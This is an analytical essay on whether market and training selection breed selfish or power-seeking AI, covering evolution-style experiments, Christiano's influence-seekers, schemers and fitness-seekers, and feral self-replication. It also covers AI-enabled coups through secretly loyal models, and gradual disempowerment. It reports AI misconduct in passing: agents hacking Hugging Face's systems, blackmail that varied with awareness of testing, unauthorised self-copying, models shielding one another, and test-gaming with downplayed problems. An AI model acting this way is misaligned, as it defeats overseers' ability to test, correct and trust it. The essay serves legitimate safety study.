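*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested what breeding by a market can do. Populations of 20 agents worked on sums with five-digit numbers over 25 rounds. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. An agent that ran out of money left the market, and a new one took its place with a reworded copy of a profitable agent's prompt. The agents were not told the payment rules or their own results, so they could not plan to exploit the rules.

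In one market, agents paid fines for wrong answers. In the other, they earned the same amount for right and wrong answers but paid for each token, the small unit of text that models produce. In both markets, about 37% of answers were correct at the start.

| | Correct answers in the last round | Tokens per answer in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Market that fined wrong answers | 94% | 443 |
| Market that charged for text | 10% | 160 |
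| No market, with agents replaced at random | 67% | 383 |

In the market that charged for text, the surviving prompts included instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Models do long sums better when they write out the steps, so selection for short answers also made the answers inaccurate. Nobody had asked for wrong answers, and they didn't help the agents. In 8 of the 10 runs of this market, every agent at the end was descended from one of the original 20.

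The random replacement serves as a control, because repeatedly rewording a prompt might change the agents by itself. The rewording seems to have made them slightly more careful, though the change could have been chance. The collapse to 10% was therefore in the opposite direction to any effect the rewording had.

The experiment partly supports each side. A market that penalised mistakes bred accurate agents, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. But a market can also breed a harmful trait that nobody chose, if the trait accompanies something people pay for. The experiment needed only 25 rounds because the model could already do sums both carefully and carelessly, and another run of the model supplied sensible variations. This is much faster than evolution that relies on random mutations to build something new.

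A real customer would soon abandon a calculator that was wrong nine times in ten. Pilgrim and colleagues think such traits are more likely to survive where people cannot check the work or don't bother to. They did not test for power-seeking, and extending their result to it would require evidence that it comes with something buyers want, such as finishing hard tasks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems to improve their scores are one reason to suspect that it sometimes does.

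### Could developers detect the trait?

In the earlier example of copying, a trait that gave AI systems a 10% advantage disappeared if, in each round, developers removed it from more than 1 in 11 (about 9%) of the copies that had it. This is easy if the trait is easy to see, but the 9% is a share of all copies with the trait, including those nobody examines. Suppose developers test a quarter of all copies, and the test detects the trait in a third of the tested copies that have it. They then remove it from only 1 in 12 of all the copies that have it, which is slightly too few, and the trait persists in about 8% of the population. If they test half the copies, it dies out. A trait with a 50% advantage would be harder to eliminate, since developers would have to remove it from more than a third of the copies that had it in each round.

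Testing also changes which versions of the trait survive. Suppose developers catch an obvious version 20% of the time and a version that appears only outside tests 2% of the time. Relative to systems that lack the trait, the obvious version shrinks by 12% a round (1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88) and the hidden version grows by almost 8% (1.1 × 0.98 = 1.078). The hidden version eventually settles at 78% of the population. Müller and his colleagues make the same point about antibiotics, that imperfect control favours whatever escapes it.

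The computer scientist Charles Ofria met this problem in an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and occasionally mutate. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. His system measured each mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then copying speeds began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them.

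Ofria then gave the test environment the same varied inputs as the main one. The organisms evolved to use random numbers so that they performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. A mutant that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards.

Some people argue that an intelligent AI could work out what developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich call this argument circular because an AI with a selfish motive to hide must already be selfish, so hiding cannot explain how selection made it selfish. They add that in a truly Darwinian story, deception would have to build up over many generations without provoking an effective response from developers, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

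The charge holds against anyone who uses scheming to explain where selfishness comes from. It does not apply to Ofria's organisms, which had no motives and no understanding of the test, yet came to behave differently during it. The response meant to stop them favoured this hiding. An AI might also acquire an unwelcome goal in some other way, perhaps from human writing or reinforcement learning, and then hide it well enough to survive selection. Selection would then explain why the goal persists, even though it did not create the goal.

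Ofria noticed the problem because he could watch the copying speeds rise. AI developers have no measure of selfishness that simple. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that developers will increasingly have to judge AI by its outward behaviour, which limits what they can learn about rare but catastrophic failures. If an agent does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it. If the agent performed a million tasks a day, it would do it about ten times a day.

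In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders also judged dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years without knowing about genes. But a breeder lives with his dogs and learns how they behave when they are hungry, frightened or left alone with food. Dogs don't behave well out of suspicion that they are being assessed for breeding, whereas Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people far less often when it wrote that it was in a test.

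We cannot yet say whether developers could meet the 9% target. They probably could for an obvious fault in a widely used product, because millions of users would be there to notice it. It would be much harder for a trait that appears only on long, unsupervised tasks. Developers would also need to act on what they found, and a company may be slow to remove a trait that makes its agents more profitable.

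### Flattery and affection

People may also encourage a harmful trait because they enjoy it. Researchers have found that training language models on human approval can make them flatter people at the expense of accuracy. Pilgrim and colleagues also cite an experiment by Batu El and James Zou in which models that had learned to compete for an audience's approval behaved more harmfully.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the new version flattered users too much. The company said that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training had contributed to the problem. This shows that users' choices can breed a fault into a model, and that a company can notice the fault and reverse it. Flattery is unusually easy to notice, though, because it appears in ordinary conversation.

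People's fondness for a model can make it harder to retire. Hendrycks predicted in 2023 that people would protect AI systems that were charming or that pleaded not to be turned off, whether or not the systems could feel anything. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and users attached to the old model campaigned for its return. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026.

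Boudry and Friederich would resist calling GPT-4o selfish. They say that we could describe a spaniel's genes as manipulating people with floppy ears, but that this adds nothing to the fact that people like floppy ears. That is reasonable, but users' affection still kept the model running after OpenAI had decided to replace it. The users' campaign was a mild obstacle that OpenAI eventually overcame. A company that depended on a model for its income as well as its customers' goodwill might find it harder to replace.

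In September 2025, Adele Lopez described examples of chatbots that had adopted mystical personas during long conversations. Some users then posted texts online that could bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. The texts varied, so versions that people found more compelling could have spread further, as chain letters do. In that case, the personas would have been under selection, even though companies still controlled the copying of the models. But these examples cannot establish how common the personas were, or whether the ones that spread best displaced the rest.

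### Going feral

An animal population goes feral when it escapes human control and breeds by itself. Boudry and Friederich concede that Hendrycks's argument would apply if AI systems did the same. AI systems that copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money could evolve to dominate people and resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich's views moved closer together as they wrote the paper. Boudry writes that he now takes such evolutionary dangers more seriously, while Friederich worries less about evolution making AI selfish but still worries about other AI disasters.

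Something like this has already happened on a small scale inside sealed computers. In Tierra, a simulation that Müller and his colleagues discuss, programs compete for memory and processing time without anyone choosing between them. Parasites evolved, and then parasites of those parasites. The programs were far too simple to threaten anyone, but they became selfish without anyone designing them to be.

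Müller and his colleagues think some current research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario. Their leading example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code and a set of programming tests determines which versions to build on. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, so this is still breeding, much as a corn grower decides what counts as a good cob. He is right for now, but the people involved no longer inspect each new version, and the system would keep producing new versions even if the tests rewarded something undesirable.

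The evidence on copying is more worrying. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly told to, and a 2026 study in which language models made unauthorised copies of themselves by breaking into other machines. These results remove the reassurance that present systems could not copy themselves at all. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this does not amount to evolution. The copies would also have to survive, differ in heritable ways and keep reproducing. Surviving and reproducing are harder for a large AI model than for an animal, because the model needs expensive chips, and their owner may notice the unauthorised use.

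In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem will be little use to regulators until someone turns it into measurements. They want assessments to cover the whole system around a model, since the model is only one part of what might evolve. This is sensible because control over reproduction can weaken gradually. A company might approve every new model but let its agents write one another's instructions, which could then evolve as the prompts did in the simulated market.

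Boudry now expects some AI to go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases it on purpose. He supports a ban on releasing self-copying agents but doubts that a release would end the world. He notes that computer viruses and antivirus programs have been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe, and that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But a parasite that kills all its hosts usually dies with them, and feral AI would be under the same restraint only as long as it needed people to run power stations and make chips.

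Feral AI might keep some habits that people bred into it. One of Boudry's readers remarked that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. How long such habits lasted would depend on whether they helped or hindered copying. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of research on feral animals and plants, notes that domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive in the wild, but that many still manage to return to it. An AI that asked permission before making each copy would leave fewer copies than one that didn't, so that habit would probably be among the first to disappear.

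Boudry and Friederich think that even an AI beyond human control might not evolve blindly. A superintelligence would have no reason to leave its development to chance, and could plan its successors as an engineer would. But planning does not make the result safe for people, because the AI would design its successors to serve its own goals, whatever those are. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) finds that populations adapt faster when systems can pass on what they have learned, and faster still when they help to choose their own successors. If the systems judge successors by a mistaken standard, the population reaches the wrong result sooner.

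According to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), humans will at first decide which AI systems receive computing power, even after those systems begin to design the next generation. This would let people control how many systems there are and which ones to keep. But if they rely on the systems' own advice about which to keep, they will already have given those systems part of the control over selection.

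## Does selection shape what an AI wants, or only what it does?

Selection depends on what a system does, so it doesn't favour one motive over another when both lead to the same behaviour. Suppose two AI agents run rival delivery companies. One wants power for its own sake, and the other wants to raise money for mosquito nets. For the first twenty years, both cut costs, win contracts and reinvest all their profits. Their accounts look the same, so an investor deciding which agent to copy has no reason to prefer either.

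If instrumental convergence holds, agents with very different final goals will often behave alike, so selection will have little effect on which goals survive. An agent could then compete well without desiring power, which makes the lack of that desire less reassuring. But an agent with decent goals could also compete as hard as the others, which weakens Hendrycks's argument that competition will eliminate such agents.

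If agents that want to buy mosquito nets leave as many copies as agents that don't, the covariance between the goal and copying in Price's equation is zero, so selection neither spreads the goal nor removes it. Selection also wouldn't protect the goal from copying errors, because agents with a garbled version would leave just as many copies. But software can check its copies for errors, and an agent has its own reasons to preserve its goals, so such drift might be slow.

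### Influence-seekers in training

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, applied similar reasoning to training in *What failure looks like* (2019). Training tries out vast numbers of policies, or ways of choosing actions, and strengthens the ones that score well. Some might aim at gaining influence. Such a policy would score well once it understood its situation well enough, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. A policy that just wanted to do the task would also score well, so developers could not tell from the scores which one they had.

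Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. He worried because many goals lead to influence-seeking, while few match what developers intend. He was somewhat reassured that training works by small changes, because a model might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. But if it still understood the task imperfectly by then, seeking slightly more influence could raise its score just as much as understanding the task slightly better. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear nearly every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

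Removing influence-seeking could be difficult. If developers give more responsibility to the systems that seem nice, then seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Catching an influence-seeker also requires the people or programs checking it to understand something that it doesn't. As AI systems become more sophisticated, developers would have to automate the checking, and the automated checkers could be influence-seekers themselves.

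At first these systems would mostly make themselves useful, since that is how to gain influence in a working society. Their incentives would change once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. For example, an army might one day ignore its general's order. If developers had been good at correcting small failures, they might have had no medium-sized failure as a warning.

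Training does not pick goals at random from a list, so the counting argument has the same weakness that Thorstad found in the theorems about power-seeking. The misconduct that developers now see also looks less far-sighted than the argument suggests. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) reports that current models routinely write code that fits only the tests they face, train on the test questions, and play down problems in their work. This suggests that they are motivated to score well, though not very consistently.

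### Motives that earn the same reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) gives a general method for predicting which motives training will strengthen. It defines a motive as anything that makes an AI favour actions it expects to lead to a particular result. To apply the method, we ask what a motive would make the AI do during training, and then whether those actions would give that motive more influence over the AI after release.

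The main example is an agent that writes code. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a rating from another AI model. Good code passes tests and gets a high rating, which leads to reward. Reward strengthens whatever motives produced the code, and those motives then shape what the agent does to the world after its release. The agent might want any outcome in this chain and still write the same code.

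| What the agent wants | Why this earns reward in training | What the agent would probably do after release |
|---|---|---|
| Reward itself, or influence over the released model (a "fitness-seeker") | The agent does whatever scores well or gets it released | Keep doing what scores well or keeps it in use |
| A distant result, such as a world full of paperclips (a "schemer") | The agent has to get through training to bring the result about | Try to gain lasting power |
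| A bundle of narrower things, such as passing tests and pleasing the rater (a "kludge") | Together, the narrow aims add up to a high reward | Anything from ordinary coding to a takeover, depending on the bundle |
| What its developers intended | Good work usually scores well | Follow its instructions |

The intended motive is at a disadvantage if the scoring contains mistakes. Suppose 5 of every 100 tests are faulty, and only code that cheats can pass them. An honest agent passes 95 and a dishonest one passes all 100. As a rough model of training, imagine that each round multiplies the strength of a motive by the share of tests that an agent with that motive passes. An honest motive that began 100 times as strong as a dishonest one would lose its lead after about 90 rounds. If only 1 test in 1,000 were faulty, its lead would last about 4,600 rounds.

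Developers can therefore favor the intended motive by fixing the tests. They can also change the instructions to match the scoring, as Anthropic did when it told a model that cheating was acceptable in a particular setting. Training rewards only what a model tries. Many current models probably finish training without discovering some of the cheats that would have been rewarded, so they stay closer to what they learned from human writing.

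In this rough picture, motives that earn exactly the same reward keep the same relative strength forever. Something other than the reward has to decide between them, and the model's author compares this to the role of prior probabilities in statistics. Several considerations point in different directions:

- **Simplicity.** A single general motive, such as wanting reward, may take up less of the network than a long list of special rules. This favours fitness-seekers and schemers.
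- **Number.** There are far more distant results to want than there are versions of wanting reward, which favours schemers if every possible goal counts equally.
- **Speed.** A schemer has to work out that good code leads to release and release leads to paperclips. A fitness-seeker can skip some of that reasoning, and a kludge can skip nearly all of it.
- **Disuse.** A schemer that spends the whole of training earning reward never uses the part of its mind that says what the reward is for. That part might wither, leaving an agent that just wants reward.
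- **Familiarity.** Developers describe the behaviour they want at length, and human writing is full of people who behave that way, so the intended motive may be easy for training to find.

Nobody has a good way to weigh these against each other, so the model is more useful for identifying possible motives than for predicting which one will appear. It does show that a high score is weak evidence of good intentions when several other motives would have led to the same score.

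Motives that lead to the same behavior in one setting can lead to different behavior when circumstances change. Before contraception, wanting sex and wanting children tended to have the same result, so natural selection did little to favor one desire over the other. Today the two desires lead to very different families. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) argues that the same is true of AI. A model that cheats on tests out of a narrow habit is unlikely to become a skilled plotter when it has more freedom. A more capable model that cheats because it wants reward might look for new ways to get it, including manipulating people. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems to learn about the marking look more like reward-seekers, but a schemer that needed good marks could have done the same.

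The model also leaves out reflection and culture, a large omission that its author concedes. An agent that thinks about its goals may revise them, and agents that share memories may pass ideas to one another, as people do. Much of what humans want comes from culture rather than from selection on their ancestors' behaviour. If AI systems come to develop goals in these ways, their training may explain only part of what they want.

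### Can developers select for motives?

Before releasing a model, developers can test for differences in motive that training rewards equally. In what some researchers call an honest test, developers offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful and give it good reason to believe the offer. A model that wants reward will accept, which reveals its motive. A model that wants influence after release will refuse, because accepting would make developers retrain it, and a schemer will usually refuse for the same reason. A company that relied on this test alone would therefore still release schemers after removing the models that want reward.

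But schemers run risks that non-schemers don't. They may mistake a test for a real opportunity and get caught. They may also be tempted to copy themselves to an outside computer or do poor work on safety research, and either could lead developers to shut them down. Schemers may therefore do slightly worse than the simple chain suggests.

Another approach is to score each step of a model's work instead of the final result, so that training does not reward the model for getting results by any available means. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, schemers do just as well under this approach, because a schemer will satisfy whatever scoring rule it must in order to be released.

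The most direct solution would be to read motives from the activity inside the network. A model has much less deliberate control over this activity than over its answers. If the readings were accurate, developers could select for good motives as Belyaev selected for tame foxes. But training against the readings might teach a network to produce misleading ones, even if the model did not intend to deceive anyone. The readings also may not yet be reliable enough to use for shaping motives.

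### Giving now or giving later

Competition continues after release, and an agent's goals could then affect how fast its wealth grows. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth and both earn 5% a round. One keeps everything, while the other gives away 1% of its wealth at the end of each round. After 100 rounds, the giver has 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, as much wealth as the other agent, so it holds 27% of their combined wealth. After 500 rounds, it holds less than 1%.

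If the generous agent had postponed its giving, after 100 rounds it would still have half of the combined wealth and could give away about 130 times its original wealth. The steady giver would by then have given away only about 12.5 times its original wealth and have 48 times left. The agent that waits has the same goal as the steady giver, but competition doesn't reduce its share of the wealth.

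An agent that spent 1% of its wealth on yachts every round would fall behind just as fast as the steady giver, so generosity isn't really what shrinks the giver's share. In *The Market Organism* (2006), the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved a more general result about which investors' consumption eventually shrinks to nothing. In their model, traders buy and sell claims that pay out if particular events happen. Each trader has beliefs about how likely the events are, a degree of patience, and a "payoff function", which describes how much satisfaction the trader gets from different amounts of consumption.

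The answer depends on a number that they call the survival index:

survival index = log β − Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

Here β is the trader's discount factor, which measures how much the trader values consumption next period compared with the same consumption now. The sum runs over the possible events, with *p* the true probability of each and *q* the probability the trader gives it. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are exactly right and grows as they become less accurate. Any trader whose index is lower than another trader's eventually vanishes from the market.

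For example, suppose Anna and Ben bet on a fair coin. Anna knows that it is fair but is impatient, with a β of 0.96, so her index is about −0.041. Ben thinks it lands heads 60% of the time, which lowers his index by 0.020, but he is more patient, with a β of 0.99, so his index is about −0.030. Ben's index is higher, so he survives and Anna vanishes. If they were equally patient, Ben would vanish instead.

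The survival index doesn't include the payoff function, so a trader's survival depends heavily on when they consume but not on what they get out of it. In Blume and Easley's simplest example, each trader spends a fraction 1 − β of their wealth every period, so a trader with a β of 0.99 spends 1%, the same as the steady giver. Competition can therefore eliminate impatient traders without favoring any particular tastes.

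This is the best formal support for the idea that competition does not select among final goals, but it holds only under strict conditions. The market must be complete, meaning that traders can buy a claim on every possible event, and the total amount of goods must not grow too fast. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) found that payoff functions can affect survival when markets are incomplete. Real markets are incomplete, since nobody sells insurance against everything. Traders in these models also cannot rob each other, lobby governments or threaten anyone.

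### A race with no rules

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson imagined a much rougher competition among colonists spreading from star to star. They settle at a star, use its resources to launch ships, and move on. Nobody can enforce property rights over empty stars, so each belongs to whoever arrives first. Hanson assumed that the colonists vary in what they want and that the process goes on long enough for the fastest to dominate the frontier.

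Suppose that, on average, two of the ships launched from each star survive to settle another. Some colonists could then build faster, riskier ships, lose one more of them on average, and still keep up their numbers while pulling ahead of everyone else. This would repeat until only one ship from each star survived on average, and nobody could risk more ships for greater speed without declining in number. The colonists at the front would be using up whole solar systems to stay there, whatever they had originally hoped to do with them.

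Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that a civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy lives could expand almost as fast as one that wants only to expand, which he called the Locusts. The first civilisation can behave almost exactly like the Locusts until it reaches the most distant galaxies it can, and then use what it has captured to make people happy. Its ships need to carry one extra instruction. A ship able to cross space and build a colony would already carry an enormous library of software and technical data, so the instruction might add a billionth to its storage and slow it by perhaps a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, the ship would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, much less than the differences luck would produce.

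Even a handicap of a trillionth would decide an endless race, but this race has to end, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are receding too fast for any ship to catch. Computers can also detect and correct copying errors far better than animals can, so a ship's original goal is less likely to be lost along the way. Hanson agreed that patient colonists could win a large share in this way, but pointed out that they would need a lot of foresight and self-control. Patience might be easier to program into a machine than to find in a person.

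The amount of selection also depends on the number of generations. *Space races* notes that colonists who settle over short distances go through many generations, while those who travel much further at each step go through few. Crossing 5 billion light years takes 500 million generations in steps of 10 light years, but only 1,000 in steps of 5 million light years. A small disadvantage that would be fatal over 500 million generations might hardly matter over 1,000.

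Shulman's argument is convincing for a goal that an agent can put off with almost no loss. But his kind colonists would take the same planets as the Locusts, just as quickly, so anyone living in their path couldn't tell the two apart.

### Copying the winner's strategy

Christiano described a more general version of this reasoning in 2019 and called it the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a winning strategy in certain two-player games where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

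Applied to AI, the assumption is that people with well-behaved AI can copy whatever an AI with bad goals does to gain influence. If people start with 99% of the world's resources, they should therefore be able to keep about 99% of the influence. They would not need goals that helped them win, because influence is useful for nearly any goal.

Christiano himself listed ways the assumption could fail. Some goals are easier to give to a machine than others. It is easier to train an AI or build an institution to raise a company's profits, which are easy to measure, than to help its customers live well. Large groups also find it easier to organise around simple goals. People may not yet know what they want in the long run, so they have to stay alive and keep thinking, and protecting them takes resources that a machine with a fixed goal can use for something else. Machines might also persuade people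 to change their minds, which would favour goals that are easy to argue for.

Other critics add that people can copy only plans they understand. An AI that always waited for its owner to follow its reasoning could not match a rival's subtler moves. It might keep up if it acted without waiting, but then its owner would no longer be in charge of it.

Threats cause a different problem, because the proof assumes that one side's loss is always the other's gain. Suppose a humane agent and a ruthless one compete for control. Each can launch an attack that has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying them both. If neither attacks, each has a 50% chance of winning. The ruthless agent values victory at 3 and everything else at 0. The humane agent also values victory at 3, but values the other's victory at 2, because the world survives.

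The humane agent moves first. If it waits, the ruthless agent will attack, since a 60% chance of 3 is worth 1.8 and a 50% chance is worth 1.5. For the humane agent, waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, attacking is worth 1.8, and surrendering immediately is worth 2, so it surrenders. It had the same weapon as its rival and moved first, but it lost because it cared more about avoiding a disaster. Selection would act on final goals in a world where contests like this were common.

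### When competition changes values after all

Postponement works only if what an agent cares about can wait. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the example of the spread of farming. Early farmers were worse fed and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win when the two fought over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. A band that wanted to keep its way of life could not farm for a thousand years and return to hunting after it had won, because farming meant giving up that way of life.

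Much of kindness can't be postponed either. A starving person cannot wait 100 rounds for a donation, and people cannot live on a planet whose farmland and electricity have gone to computing centres while they wait for help. If leaving people enough to live on takes 1% of an AI system's resources each round, the system's share falls to 27%, like the steady giver's. It can avoid this by taking everything now and making amends later. So the argument that good goals can survive competition offers little protection to people alive during that competition, because those goals would survive by producing the same behaviour as bad ones.

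Some agents may also object to expansion itself. *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering* argues that the plan of expanding first and deciding what to value later applies much less well to agents concerned with suffering than to Shulman's colonists. An agent that believed expansion would cause a great deal of suffering would have a reason to hold back from the start that its rivals lacked.

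Rules that forbid a winning strategy have the same effect. An agent that refuses to lie cannot copy a strategy that depends on lying, however patient it is, so it falls behind unless customers can verify and reward its honesty. Instrumental convergence does not weaken this part of Hendrycks's argument, because it concerns limits on an agent's means rather than its ends.

Attitudes to risk can matter too. Imagine an investment that multiplies an agent's wealth by 1.6 or by 0.5 with equal probability. Its average return is 5% a round, the same as the safe investment in the earlier example. But one good round and one bad round together multiply wealth by 0.8, so an agent that stakes everything on it every round will almost certainly be ruined. If a thousand copies of an agent each make a separate bet and pool the results, they will get close to 5%. Competition therefore favours agents that are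 nearly indifferent to risks that affect their copies separately but careful about risks that affect all of them at once. An AI model would face the second kind of risk if the discovery of a flaw could make every customer drop it on the same day.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, thinks the hardest rival for good values to compete with is one that cares only about growing. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete?* (2025), he calls such value systems "locust-like". They never have to stop growing to enjoy what they have gained, and nothing else they care about limits their growth.

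In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson predicts that evolution will eventually make our descendants want more descendants directly, as an abstract goal. Humans have many separate desires, such as for sex, status and food, that led to children in the conditions where humans evolved. When conditions change, these desires may no longer lead to children, but a creature that simply wants descendants can work out how to have them.

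This prediction is strongest for creatures with a jumble of desires and weaker for an agent that plans. The agent that wants to buy mosquito nets can also work out what to do in new conditions, since it knows that it needs a successful company first. This requires one more step of reasoning, which would take a superintelligence almost no effort. But the agent must also keep its goal of buying nets through a very long period in which buying them would only slow it down. If a motive tends to weaken when it goes unused for long enough, as it might in a schemer during training, an agent could start by seeking power as a means and end up wanting it for its own sake.

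## Would one superintelligence without a desire for power protect us?

Suppose a company builds a superintelligence that neither wants nor seeks power. The machine does what its owners ask, takes no more than each job requires and switches off when told. The reassuring argument may well be right that people are safe from it. But other companies and governments will be building machines too, and a machine that doesn't seek power would not be much use for protecting people from them.

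Hendrycks tells a story in which one good system is enough to protect us. A fictional laboratory called OpenMind discovers how to build human-level AI, makes it safe, and sells it so cheaply that others have little reason to develop a rival. OpenMind comes to dominate AI as Google dominates internet search. Hendrycks thinks this is highly improbable, partly because everyone at the laboratory would have to stay trustworthy. A low price would also deter only rivals who want the same product. An army that wants a machine to attack power stations will still build its own if OpenMind's refuses to do it.

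### Can good AI hold bad AI in check?

The journalist Billy Perrigo asked LeCun what would happen if a person with an urge to dominate programmed that urge into an AI. LeCun answered that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", and that smarter, good systems would take down the bad ones, as police and armies do with people. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if anyone could download a powerful model. LeCun replied that police in the United States have a legal monopoly on force even though many people there own very powerful weapons.

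American police prevent armed gangs from taking over the country, which is the kind of outcome in dispute, but tens of thousands of people still die from gunshots every year. A country can survive that rate of failure because each gun kills few people, but it might not survive the same rate with weapons that could each kill millions.

LeCun's best point is that the good systems would have a head start. Suppose a rogue system begins with a hundred-thousandth of the defenders' computing power and doubles it every two weeks, while the defenders' stays the same. The rogue system would need about 33 weeks to catch up, so the defenders would have a long time to notice it. If progress is as gradual as LeCun expects, their machines should also be about as clever as the attacker's. A defence like this has already worked once, when Hugging Face's staff used AI to detect the agents from OpenAI, though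 only after the agents had got in.

But a defender as intelligent as its attacker may still be at a disadvantage. The defender of a computer system has to fix every flaw, because an attacker needs only one to break in. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own internal systems. If those were 99.9% of the total, about 18 would remain. In software, the defender may still have the advantage in the long run, because a fixed flaw stays fixed and developers can search their code before anyone else sees it.

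Defence looks harder in biology, because one person can release a virus but a vaccine has to reach billions of people. A defending AI might design the vaccine in an afternoon and then wait months for factories to make it and clinics to give it. LeCun's 2019 argument that specialised defenders beat general-purpose attackers is about which side thinks better, so it doesn't address delays in production and delivery.

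Restraint also puts the defender at a disadvantage, as it did the humane agent that surrendered to a ruthless one with the same weapon. An AI police force must also be willing to report other machines, and the experiments in which models protected one another are a reason not to assume it would be.

Even a willing and capable defender would need a great deal of power. To police other machines, it must be able to see what they are doing, get into the computers they run on and stop them. A superintelligence that never seeks power will not acquire those abilities by itself. Without them it stays harmless but protects no one, so people would have to provide them, which would make it one of the most powerful things on Earth. It might not enjoy holding that power, but everyone else's safety would still depend on who gives it orders.

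### Obedient machines and ambitious people

Zador and LeCun promised safety only from machines that act without human orders. A perfectly obedient machine with no ambitions of its own will still serve its owner's. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, which summarises a 2025 report, argues that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. It identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects as the most likely plotters. It describes AI that would surpass the best human experts at things like strategic planning, weapons development and hacking.

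At present, a coup needs accomplices. Even a dictator relies on soldiers to fire and officials to process paperwork, and any of them may refuse or talk. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each independently has a 1% chance of giving it away, the chance that all keep quiet is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Machines that can do these people's jobs remove this protection. If the machines run copies of the same model and one copy will go along with the plot, the others probably will too.

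Forethought identifies three ways in which AI could make coups easier:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A president could order military robots that obey the head of state, and they would go on obeying after he cancelled the next election.
- **Secret loyalty.** A developer could train a model to serve him on receiving some signal, then sell it to the army. Tests that never included the signal would find nothing wrong.
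- **Exclusive access.** A company that kept its best model to itself could give a few executives the equivalent of a huge staff of expert planners and hackers, at a time when nobody outside had anything comparable.

The machine does not need to want power in any of these cases. Its lack of ambition even makes it a better accomplice, because a plotter with obedient machines would not have to worry about ambitious generals, who have always been a danger to dictators.

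If a person tried to take over a country using AI, the AI might end up in control instead. The plotter would have to trust the machines with weapons and could not easily use people to watch them, so a system that was only pretending to be loyal would have an excellent opportunity to seize power. If the machines did hand the country to the person who told them to conquer it, engineers would at least have learned how to make powerful AI do as it is told.

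One remedy is to train AI to refuse to take part in a coup. Every copy of a model trained this way would refuse, so the ability to run many copies, which helps the plotter, can also work against him. But the model would then no longer be simply obedient, and it would need a standard for deciding which orders to refuse. A plotter can disguise the work by dividing it up, so that one copy schedules a troop exercise and another drafts a statement about public order without either detecting the coup. He might also retrain the model.

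In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun calls concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". He fears that a few companies will control everything people read and hear, and he wants AI to be in everybody's hands.

Giving many people their own superintelligence would reduce the danger from exclusive access, but it would also create more attackers. Suppose 1% of potential owners would use a superintelligence to seize power or kill people. With one owner, the chance of an attack is 1%. With 1,000 owners, about ten would attack, and the other 990 would have to stop them. Whether that is an improvement depends on how well defence works against attack. LeCun's case for open AI therefore depends on his confidence that good AI can stop bad AI.

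### Losing control without a coup

People might lose control even if nobody plotted to take it and every machine did as it was told, a possibility Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Companies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because people can vote, complain and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to work, fight, pay taxes and pass on ideas. If AI could meet those needs instead, institutions would have less reason to look after people.

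Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike that halved wages would cost it 30% of its revenue, so it would have to negotiate. If machines did most of the work and wage taxes brought in only 5%, the same strike would cost it 2.5%. Several governments that depend on oil revenue allow their citizens little say, which suggests what might follow. Norway is a hopeful exception, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

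Losses in one area would also make it harder to resist losses in another. Voters might ask their government to tax the companies that replaced them, but by then those companies would fund most of the government's work. They might try to organise a protest, but machines would be writing much of the news and doing much of the work of persuading people.

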